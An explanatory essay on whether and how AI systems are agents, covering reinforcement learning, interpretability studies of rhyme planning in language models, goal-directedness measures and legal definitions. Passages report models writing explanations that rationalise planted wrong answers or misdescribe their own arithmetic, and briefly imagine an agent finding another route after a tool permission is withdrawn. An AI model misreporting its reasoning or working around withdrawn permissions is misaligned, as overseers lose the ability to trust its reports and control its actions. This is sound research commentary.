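In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* describes two ways of doing this. In model-free learning, the system finds the best action for each situation without learning how the environment works. In model-based learning, it also learns what follows from each action, so it can simulate a sequence of actions before taking any of them. The distinction is close to the one psychologists draw between habitual and goal-directed control in rats.

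Suppose that a delivery robot turns left or right at a junction and then chooses one of two rooms. The rewards are invented.

| Room | Turn that leads there | Usual reward | Reward after the tenant of B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 2 | 2 |
| B | Left | 8 | 0 |
| C | Right | 5 | 5 |
| D | Right | 4 | 4 |

After long practice, a model-free robot and a model-based one both turn left and deliver to B. Then B's tenant leaves, and the building's manager sends both robots a notice. The model-based robot changes one number on its map. The best room on the left is now worth 2 and the best on the right 5, so it turns right on its next run.

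The model-free robot has a stored value of 8 for turning left and 5 for turning right, but no map that the notice could change, so it has to find the empty room itself. If it moves a stored value halfway towards what it finds each time, the value of B drops to 4 on the first run. The value of turning left stays at 8, because the robot rates the turn by the stored values of the rooms beyond it and has not yet reached B. The value of turning left falls to 6 on the second run and 4 on the third, and on the fourth run the robot turns right.

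In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency takes a range of forms. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model to search forward can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. For example, the model-based robot responds to the fact that C now gives more reward than anything on the left because it represents that fact and compares it with the alternatives. The model-free robot represents only how much reward each turn has brought, not what lies behind each door.

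This is a good argument that something in the model-based robot plays the role that a reason plays in a person. Butlin and Dung disagree about whether that is enough. Dung also requires that a system can consider its reasons as reasons, and the robot can't ask whether deliveries are worth making.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) had earlier set a lower threshold for agency, counting reinforcement learners as agents and supervised learners as non-agents. The reason is that a reinforcement learner's outputs affect what it encounters next, and its training makes use of this. A supervised learner is trained on examples with the right answers attached, and it adjusts until its own answers match. A spam filter learns in roughly this way, and its verdict on one message normally has no effect on which message comes next.

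Developers first train language models to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, which is much like supervised learning, and then usually apply reinforcement learning to whole answers. So we can't tell from a model's training alone whether it produces a given sentence the way the spam filter would or the way the robot would.

### One pass through a language model

The software that runs a language model breaks the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers, which go through a stack of layers. In each layer, one component, called attention, moves information between positions in the text, and another works on each position separately. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token from the result at the last position. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts another pass.

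A language model uses the same layers on every pass, however hard the question is. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a system which spends constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. In *What's the plan*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that the argument also applies to planning within a pass, but they think it leaves room for simpler planning, like the kind people do when they speak.

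A network with a fixed number of layers can still compute in several steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a second network that approximates the model with 30 million "features", units that often correspond to something a person can name, and traced which features strengthened which others. Then they suppressed some features or injected others in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the tracing.

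In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active between the features for Dallas and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated alongside the two steps. Still, a system that answers through an unstated middle step is doing something other than matching a stimulus to a stored response.

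### The rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues then gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic wrote afterwards that its researchers had guessed the model was writing word by word without much forethought. If so, it would look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, which also had to make sense.

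The tracing suggested otherwise. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They suppressed "rabbit", and the line ended in "habit". The words before it changed too, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- They suppressed the features for the rhyme sound, and the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.
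- They suppressed both candidate words and injected "green", moving the intervention from one token to the next. It had an effect only at the line break.
- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

The most important result here is that the earlier words changed to suit the new ending, so the coming word was influencing the model's choice of the words before it. If only the last word had changed, the features might have been a store from which the model retrieved a rhyme when it needed one.

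Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, perhaps because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They say that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. So the study shows that such planning happens, but not how often.

Later work on open models has found less planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, improvises on the same poetry task. Maar and colleagues found more evidence of planning in a study of 23 open models. They computed the average difference between a model's internal state after lines ending in one rhyme and after lines ending in another, then added that difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first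 line shifted the second line to the new rhyme in all the models. For example, a line that had ended "where true joy will sing" instead ended "bathed in a golden light". Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

But the rhyme sound comes from the last word of the first line. Altering the model's state at that word is a little like swapping the word itself, so the rhyme could change even if the model worked nothing out until the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a mechanism of roughly this kind in the Qwen-3 models. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of verse become active, and attention retrieves the sound from the first line.

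Both groups therefore checked whether the middle of the line led up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the right kind of rhyme more often than chance would predict, even though it could no longer see the line it was supposed to rhyme with. Hanna and Ameisen pushed a model towards a new rhyme and compared the lines it then wrote with those it had written before. While they kept pushing, the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either beginning, so the new beginning had not made the new rhyme any easier to reach. The tests measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that many models lean towards a rhyme as they write and few build a line around it.

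Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan*, show how easily one can mistake stored information for a plan. They trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break, and these worked well on the largest model in each of three families. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In Gemma-3-27B it redirected up to 63 per cent of the lines, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, ran a similar test on small models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the Claude result holds, not as refuting it.

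The dispute resembles the one over whether the spider *Portia* plans its route or only keeps a bearing. When writing a poem, a model might represent a particular word and write towards it, or it might represent only a sound it will need later. The experiments support the first description for Claude 3.5 Haiku in some poems, and the second for most of the open models.

### Steps that the model writes down

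Many current models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Later passes read the trace, so a model can write down an intermediate result and then use it. This lets the model go beyond the fixed number of steps in a single pass, and the trace often reads like a person deliberating. The trace is deliberation in the sense used here only if its steps affect the answer.

Models' explanations don't always reveal what influenced their answers. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that rationalised those answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues found similar unreliability in newer reasoning models in 2025. The suggested answer must already have been influencing the model before it wrote the explanation. A commenter on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post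 about a study of Claude, points out that this resembles how the model chose rhymes before writing the lines that led to them. In one arithmetic example, the model settled on the number that a calculation should reach and then produced steps that reached it.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Inside the model, one pathway had estimated that the sum was near 92 while another had worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. The explanation came after the answer, so it is not a reasoning trace, but it shows that a model's account can closely imitate how people describe a process and still be wrong about how the model itself did the calculation.

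None of this shows that traces usually have no effect on the answer. The experiments on rationalising planted an answer, and a model without a hint may have only its steps to work from. A more direct test is to change a step. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and the total is 408. If someone changes 340 to 350 before the model writes the total, and the total becomes 418, the model was using the written step. If the total stays at 408, the model may have computed the product without the trace, or it may have corrected the false step, which would mean that the model had some control over the trace.

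We have to judge whether a trace is deliberation for each kind of task, and perhaps for each answer, and we can't do so from the text's appearance alone.

### How strongly a system pursues a goal

Another approach is to ignore a system's inner workings and measure how far its behaviour depends on the consequences. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who waters his grass because watering makes it green. If his grass needed less water, he would water it less. They treat this kind of adaptation as the most important feature of goal-directed agents. This approach is a broader version of the test in which experimenters make a rat dislike the food it has been working for and see whether it keeps working.

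Adaptation comes in degrees. One can measure how fast a system adapts, to which changes, and how well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how well it adapts by its regret, the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. If an AI assistant has to buy the cheapest train ticket and, after prices change, pays £26 when a £20 ticket is available, its regret is £6. The largest regret over many such changes shows how far one can rely on the system to pursue the goal. A system can also have a goal that nobody gave it. A model that shifts its answers to suit each user's politics may be aiming to please, and one could check by changing what pleases the user and seeing whether the answers change too.

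Researchers who rank language models on adaptation disagree widely. MacDermott and colleagues borrow Dennett's ranking of creatures by how they adapt: through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last and highest group, since the models learn from human writing and can pick up more from a prompt. Miehling and colleagues grade systems partly by their grasp of how actions lead to outcomes. On that measure they put language models below a self-driving car, because the car has a model of what steering does and a language model, they say, has only correlations between prompts and responses.

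The rhyme study gives some reason to think this rating is too low, at least where the outcome is the model's own text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a representation of how a line would end affected the words leading up to that ending. But the study provides little evidence about outcomes outside the text, such as whether a customer receives a parcel.

A single score for a whole model could also mislead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and suppressing its features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. Yet it showed little planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time,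 as planning for each becomes worthwhile in training. Nainani and Watts found that Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvising even from one token to the next when it writes computer code.

### Why neither word fits

Each pass through the model would count as a reflex on Loeb's proposal, because a prompt sets it off, it runs through a fixed series of steps, and nothing can interrupt it midway. But the output in the rhyme study depended on something that worked like an aim, which counts against calling the process a reflex. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of the ending, the model wrote different words leading to the new ending.

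The pass is a fixed rule, as the spinal frog's wiping may be, but a fixed rule can include a comparison of outcomes, as it does in the model-based robot. Someone might also object that a language model has no aims at all. Everything it does would then be trivially independent of its aims, so the term "reflex" would not distinguish a blurted word from a hundred-page proof.

Deliberation involves weighing considerations and having that weighing affect behaviour, and language models often seem to have one part without the other. The hidden computation before a rhyme affects which word the model writes, but it is hard to call it weighing. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the model settled on one, and there is no sign that it treated anything as a reason to choose "rabbit". A written trace has the form of weighing, with considerations on each side, but it doesn't always affect the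 answer. The word "deliberation" fits much better when both parts are present, as they would be in a trace whose steps produce the answer.

Some researchers apply the word "deliberate" to much simpler processes. *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* describes a simple learning program as a "deliberating agent" because it develops its own patterns of response instead of having them programmed in advance. By that standard, a rat that presses a lever from habit also deliberates, because nobody programmed the habit.

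### The comparison with idle movements

O'Shaughnessy's category of sub-intentional acts seems to fit behaviour that is neither rote nor deliberate. A language model produces most of its words without a written plan or an accurate account of how it produced them, much as a reader moves her tongue without noticing. If moving her tongue is something she does, one might think that producing the words is something the model does.

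A reader's tongue movements might count as actions only because she is already an agent. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier points out that people do a great deal automatically, such as breathing or walking while they think. They are agents because they can also act autonomously. The difference between automatic and autonomous behavior seems fairly obvious in living beings, but not in artificial systems. Whether a language model is an agent at all is an open question, so we can't assume that it is one in order to decide whether its words are actions.

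The comparison is weak in two other ways. The tongue's wandering is incidental to reading, whereas writing words is the main thing a language model does. The wandering also produces nothing, while the words may produce a rhyme, a working program or a booked flight. That makes the model's words more like purposive behaviour than the tongue's movement is, even though the case for attributing them to an agent is weaker.

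A language model can do something a little like noticing and stopping. It can't interrupt a forward pass, but each pass processes the words already written, so the model can retract an earlier sentence in a later one. This counts as the model catching its own mistake only if something in the model was keeping the text to a goal. Otherwise, the correction is just a likely continuation of a text that contains a mistake. An experimenter could look for such a goal by changing it and checking whether the corrections change too.

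## Sorting AI systems by a line, a scale or a profile

An experimenter who ran such a test would learn whether a model's corrections depend on a goal. She still could not say whether the model is an agent, because people who hold the threshold, single-scale and profile views would draw different conclusions from her results. Four systems bring out the differences:

- A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm.
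- A chess program has played millions of games against itself and learned how good each move tends to be in each kind of position. It is model-free, so it plays the best-rated move without looking ahead.
- A language model answers "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It writes no reasoning trace and needs only one pass.
- A language model spends hours repairing a faulty program. It writes a reasoning trace, edits files, runs tests and reads the results before it tries something else.

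The last two may contain the same network, with the same weights (the numbers set during training). They differ in the software around the network, which during the repair adds the result of each step to the text the model reads next.

| View | Thermostat | Chess program | One-word answer | Hours of repair work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at intention | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Threshold at guidance | Disputed | Probably | No | Probably |
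| Threshold at minimal agency | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Single scale | Lowest | Disputed | Disputed | Highest |
| Profile | Keeps one state steady and learns nothing | Learned from its own games, does not plan | Draws on wide knowledge, does nothing until asked | Plans and changes files, for a goal that someone else set |

Davidson's test excludes the thermostat and the chess program because they lack language, which he thought was necessary for having beliefs. It does not exclude language models so easily. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, gives another reason to exclude them. A map represents a town only because people drew it and read it that way, whereas a belief represents its object without depending on people to give it meaning. Longin thinks the symbols in a computer are like those on the map, because developers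 decide what they stand for.

The comparison suits a program whose symbols a programmer chose better than it suits a trained network. Researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, that nobody had put there. Longin accepts that learning systems develop internal representations but does not explain why these fall short.

Davidson's own reasoning suggests a better way to decide. He thought that a believer must be able to notice that it was wrong, like a man who expects a coin in his pocket, turns the pocket out and finds none. A model that answers "Austin" and stops has no chance to notice a mistake. During the repair, the model may write that an edit will make a test pass, run the test, see it fail and write that it had misunderstood the fault. The model has something close to what Davidson asked for if that last sentence changes what it tries next, but not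 if the sentence is only what people tend to write at such moments. Experimenters could edit the sentence and check whether the model's next attempt changes, so at least part of this dispute is open to evidence.

Frankfurt's notion of guidance separates the two language-model cases more clearly. Nothing can correct the answer "Austin" while the model is producing it, whereas in the repair work the model can undo an edit that broke something. A thermostat also corrects deviations, but Frankfurt distinguished what an agent guides from what a mechanism inside the agent guides, and a thermostat is only a mechanism. His account doesn't settle whether the whole device guides the heating or there is no agent to guide it.

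### Longin's middle ground

Every entry in the row for minimal agency is disputed, and Longin bases his proposal on one reading of that row. He contrasts Davidson's narrow notion of agency with a broad one, the minimal agency of Barandiaran and colleagues. He argues that the narrow notion applies to no AI system and the broad notion to all of them, because every AI system is distinct from its surroundings, uses computing resources to affect them, and has a goal, such as a smaller error, a larger reward or a finished task. So neither notion distinguishes a robotic vacuum cleaner from a program that converses. Longin concludes that agency in artificial systems must come in degrees.

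He proposes a "discrete scale" with the broad notion at the bottom, the narrow notion at the top and other sets of criteria in between. For one middle level he borrows an account by Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly of how young children and other primates might keep track of what others believe without having the concept of belief. A system at this level can do the following:

- It can link the movements of things it observes to goals.
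- It has a field within which it encounters objects.
- It registers an object's location when it encounters the object.
- It keeps track of that registration as the scene changes.

Longin's scale has discrete levels. Each level is a yes-or-no test, and two systems on the same level have the same agency, just as two pupils with a B have the same grade whatever their marks. The scale supports the claim that some systems have more agency than others, since a system on a higher level has more than one below it, but it doesn't support the claim that agency increases continuously. Someone who believes in thresholds could accept the whole scheme and say that there are three or four of them.

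A ladder also requires anything on a higher level to meet the conditions of the levels below. Longin suggests another middle level with conditions drawn from Steward, which include having a body and some form of subjectivity. A cockerel might meet Steward's conditions without keeping track of what other animals have registered, while a program with no body might do the tracking. Neither would rank above the other, so the levels would form a profile rather than a ladder.

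His scale also does less than he wanted. It puts every kind of AI system he considered in 2020 at the lowest level, so it separates them no better than the broad notion did. By his own account, ordinary rule-following programs, ordinary learning systems and programs built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions don't reach the middle level, and only a future hybrid might.

### Goals that someone else supplied

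These systems may not qualify even for the lowest level, minimal agency. Longin explains that it requires norms that the system generates and a boundary that doesn't depend on an outside observer. He then says that a programmed goal trivially satisfies the requirement about norms. But a thermostat's set temperature comes from whoever turned the dial. He also notes that Barandiaran and colleagues were sceptical about applying their conditions to artificial systems. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros have since applied the conditions to current large language models and concluded that these models are not agents. On the strict reading, every entry in the table's row for minimal agency is "no".

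Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, draw a line in nearly the same place. They argue that a bacterium has basic agency but current AI systems do not, mainly because people specified in advance what these systems should optimise.

As it stands, this reason excludes too much, because a bacterium did not choose its goals any more than the chess program did. Evolution fixed what *Escherichia coli* swims towards, and Adler's mutants swim towards galactose although they can't use it. A better version of the argument concerns what happens when a system fails. A bacterium that stops regulating its exchanges with its surroundings dies, so its activity can go well or badly for the bacterium itself. If the heating breaks down, the people in the room get cold but the thermostat is not harmed, and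 if the chess program loses every game, that matters only to whoever wanted it to win.

That is a real difference, and better planning would not remove it. But it concerns what is at stake for a system, not how the system controls what it does. A repair model that got around every obstacle would still fall below the line, while a bacterium that runs and tumbles by a simple rule would be above it. The line is therefore little help in predicting what a system will do, though it may be exactly right for deciding whether anything can be good or bad for the system.

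Formosa and colleagues also argue that language models react to prompts and can't adapt to new contexts by themselves. This is true of the one-word answer but less true of the repair work, where the results of the model's own tests change what it does next, although its weights stay fixed. They also compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, since developers impose an AI system's values through training. But these people are agents, even if they lack autonomy, so the comparison can't show that AI systems are not agents. Formosa and colleagues put autonomy on a spectrum, on which a self-driving car ranks above a remote-controlled one. They therefore draw a line for agency but accept degrees of autonomy, even among things that are not agents.

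The philosopher Elena Popa (2021) describes a different dependence on people. She allows that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, but argues that they cannot be morally responsible because they rely on the human goals and values in their design. This is a good reason to look for a responsible person behind a harmful system, but a weaker reason to deny that the system acted, since an employee who carries out her firm's plans still acts. Popa could answer that the employee, unlike the repair model, took the job for goals of her own.

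Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil draw their line at individual learning, which divides the four systems. A thermostat has learned nothing. The chess program seems to pass because it learned from its own games, although a thousand copies might share that history. The answer "Austin" reflects training on text that other people wrote. The repair work also reflects what happened during the last few hours, but if the record of those hours disappears when the task ends, the individual that learned from them existed for only an afternoon.

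### Definitions that someone could test

Some researchers have tried to make the question precise enough to answer by measurement. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2023 that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the device on when the room was cold, making the room colder, so it is not an agent by this definition.

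Suppose the rules of chess change so that the player who loses the king wins. A copy of the program that has stopped learning will still protect its king, while a copy still in training will learn to give it away. Whether the program passes therefore depends on whether training counts as part of the system. The same is true of the model that gives a one-word answer, since nothing in a single pass could show it that its answers now have other effects. Even the thermostat passes if the engineer who would rewire it counts as part of the system. The repair model can adapt within the task. If the command that used to save a file starts to delete it, the model can find that the file is gone and save its work another way.

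Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes or a no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues offer a graded measure. Someone names a possible goal and works out how much better she can predict a system's choices by supposing that it favours whatever serves that goal than by supposing that it chooses at random. For a device that can only switch the heating on or off, random choice gives each option a probability of 0.5. If the device makes the choice that keeps the room at a steady temperature nine times out of ten, the average gain is

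0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per choice.

A device that always makes that choice scores 1 bit, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. A reliable thermostat therefore gets the highest possible score for anything with two options. The chess program can score higher partly because it has more options. White has 20 legal first moves, so a program can score at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, on that move. The score also depends on which goals the experimenter thinks to test. A program that played only to arrange its pawns in a pattern would look almost aimless to an experimenter who tested only for winning.

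Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a condition that every agent must meet, without claiming that every system that meets it is an agent. Suppose that at time *t* a system turns an input *I*ₜ into an output *R*ₜ by a rule *T*ₜ. The system meets the condition if its next rule, *T*ₜ₊₁, depends on the present rule and output, so that its own activity changes how it handles later inputs. A system with a memory but a fixed rule does not meet the condition.

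They simulated three devices. The first was a thermostat whose response to a signal did not change. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. It had memory, but its rule did not change. The third was a memristor with a slow mechanism that adjusts its sensitivity, and only this one met the condition. The simulated thermostat was a poor stand-in for a real one because it switched on a fixed timetable regardless of its input, but a real one would also fail if its switching rule never changed. The adjustable memristor shows how little the condition requires, since hardly anyone would call an electrical component an agent.

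The chess program meets the condition while it is learning and stops meeting it when training ends. Whether a language model meets it depends on what counts as the rule. If the rule is the network's weights, the model does not meet the condition, because the weights stay the same throughout the repair. The model does meet it if the rule is everything that determines how it will handle the next input, since that includes the text so far, which the model's own output keeps changing.

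This is an instance of a general claim that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making four choices, which together they call a reference frame:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which variables could have caused its outputs
- which goals count as meaningful
- which changes in its output count as adaptation

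One could say, for instance, that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C. To rule that out, an observer needs some principle about what makes a goal meaningful. Abel and colleagues also quote Kenton and colleagues' remark that whether one finds an agent in a causal model depends on the choice of variables. In the repair case, the result depends mostly on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If she draws it around the network alone, she finds the same fixed process that produced "Austin", but if she includes its software and files, she finds something that changes course when a test fails.

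Kagan and colleagues object that making agency relative to a frame turns it into a property of a perspective, not of the system. Abel and colleagues could reply that speed is also relative to a frame, yet there is an objective fact about how fast a train moves relative to the track. This reply would only partly succeed, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames formally. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that an observer has to choose. Some choices may be better than others, and they suggest that one could prefer frames that help to predict or explain. The objection also creates a difficulty for Kagan and colleagues' own condition, since an observer can't apply it to a language model without choosing what to count as the rule.

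Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, combines a line with a scale. An agent must have five elements, each at least in part:

- standing goals or commitments
- perception of its situation
- appraisal of how much the situation matters
- choice among permitted behaviours
- feedback that leads it to revise what it does

Above this minimum, agency comes in degrees. Ferreira scores a system 0, ½ or 1 on each of nine elements, the five above plus four more, and expresses the total as a percentage.

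| System | Score | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 22% | No |
| Chatbot without memory | 33% | No |
| Chat assistant with memory and tools | 39% | Yes |
| Game program that learns by playing itself | 50% | Yes |
| Coding agent with tools | 56% | Yes |

The chatbot and the assistant differ on one element, appraisal, for which the assistant gets half a point. So whether something is an agent can depend on half a point that an assessor awards after inspecting it, and Ferreira advises assessors to flag such close calls. A high percentage also doesn't guarantee that a system meets the minimum, because the percentage measures how many parts are present, while the minimum depends on which ones. An approach to software design that weighs the value of helping a user against the cost of interrupting scores 61 per cent, more than the coding agent. A system that followed only this approach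 would still fall short, because in Ferreira's judgement it has no constrained choice of behaviour. Ferreira reports no experiments, so the figures only illustrate the method.

| Proposal | Question | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects? | Yes or no, for a given choice of variables |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How much does a goal help to predict its choices? | Graded, for a given goal |
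| Kagan and colleagues | Does its own activity change how it handles later input? | Yes or no, and "yes" is not enough for agency |
| Abel and colleagues | Does it meet four conditions within a chosen frame? | Yes or no, with room for degrees |
| Ferreira | Does it have five elements, and how fully does it have all nine? | Yes or no at the minimum, graded above it |

### Separating, checking and predicting

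A classification of AI systems should at least separate systems that differ in ways people care about. A threshold at minimal agency doesn't do this on either reading, because it puts all four systems on the same side. A threshold at guidance does better because it separates the one-word answer from the repair work, but it groups the repair work with the chess program.

A single scale allows finer distinctions, but people who use one disagree about the order. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) rate kinds of AI by four conditions: interaction with the surroundings, autonomy, adaptability and goals that guide behaviour. They credit reinforcement learners with interaction, adaptability and a little autonomy, and say that systems built on large models arguably show the highest level of agency so far. Ferreira ranks a chatbot without memory below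 a game program that learns by playing itself. These views don't strictly conflict, because Wissuchek and Zschech also have in mind language models that break a task into steps and carry them out. But the two assessments lead to opposite rankings of the one-word answer and the chess program.

The profile view makes the disagreement easy to understand. The chess program learned from the consequences of its own moves, but it only plays chess. The model that answers "Austin" can combine facts about almost anything, but it pursues nothing once it has answered. Dung's rule ranks one system above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension, so there may be no answer to which of these two has more agency. The profile view therefore separates all four systems, and this is useful because the dimensions concern things that matter when people use a system.

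Some of those dimensions are also fairly easy to check. An observer can count how often a person has to step in during the repair to help assess autonomy and efficacy. Planning is harder to check, because experimenters have to change a representation or a written step and see whether the later behaviour changes, as they did with the rhymes. Acting for reasons is the hardest, because Dung requires that a system can consider its reasons as reasons, and a language model can write the appropriate sentences whether or not they affect anything. A threshold at intention has the same difficulty, and the whole classification depends on resolving it. A single scale can be checked only if its defenders say what quantity it measures. MacDermott and colleagues do, so anyone with enough records of a system's choices can calculate its score.

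Prediction is a harder requirement to meet. Suppose someone withdraws the repair model's permission to use a tool it has relied on. The model might stop, ask for the permission back or look for another way to do the same thing. Knowing that it is an agent, or that it scores 56 per cent, doesn't help much to predict which it will do. It helps more to know that the model plans over many steps, adapts when its actions have unexpected effects and treats some limits as fixed. The first two facts belong in a profile like Dung's, but the third is not among his dimensions. A profile can therefore omit information that someone needs.

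MacDermott and colleagues' measure does well on this test almost by definition, because it measures how well a goal predicts choices. But it covers only the goals and circumstances that someone has examined, and people usually worry about new cases. Investigators of security incidents in 2026 explained what AI agents did by citing the agents' motives, which would add nothing to an explanation of what a thermostat does. Such explanations count in favour of treating these systems as goal-directed, though it is easier to find a motive after the event than to predict an action from one.

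### Cut-offs in law

People who write rules need a definite answer about each case, which may seem to favour the threshold view. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, refers to "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system. These levels do little to determine which systems meet the definition. The Act's introductory notes explain that such systems have some degree of independence from human involvement, and any amount above zero seems to be enough. This makes autonomy here a bare property in Kirby's sense.

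The thermostat has that much independence, since it runs without an operator. It still falls outside the definition because an AI system must also infer from its input how to produce its output, and the introductory notes exclude systems that only carry out rules people wrote. The chess program counts as an AI system, and so does the language model, whether it answers in a word or works for hours.

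The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties on some systems than on others, but it doesn't sort them by degree of agency. Much depends on what people use a system for, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that bring extra duties if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

A rule can sort AI models by a numerical cut-off without assuming that a model changes in kind at that number. Driving gets worse gradually with each drink, for example, but lawmakers still set an alcohol limit, choosing one that police can measure and that accident evidence supports. They need a reason for putting the limit in roughly the right place, but not for choosing it over a slightly different one. So the fact that rules need cut-offs is no evidence that agency begins at a threshold.

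The law can also give something the status of an agent while philosophers still disagree about whether it is one. Fourie separates legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties, from moral agency. A newborn baby has legal rights but can't sign a contract. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, although whether companies are moral agents is still disputed. An AI system might likewise become a legal agent without being a moral one, though Fourie classes this possibility as controversial. Lawmakers who took that step would be deciding how to allocate rights and duties, and their decision would not show that the repair model acts in Davidson's or Frankfurt's sense.

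A regulator could set cut-offs on a profile as easily as on a single scale. For example, she could require a person to approve whatever a system does once it passes set levels of both autonomy and efficacy. That rule would cover the repair model if it could change software that people depend on, but not the one-word answer. She would have to defend the two levels, but she could point to the harm that systems above them can cause before anyone notices. A rule that applied only to systems with intentions would be much harder to enforce, because a court would first have to decide whether the repair model believes anything.
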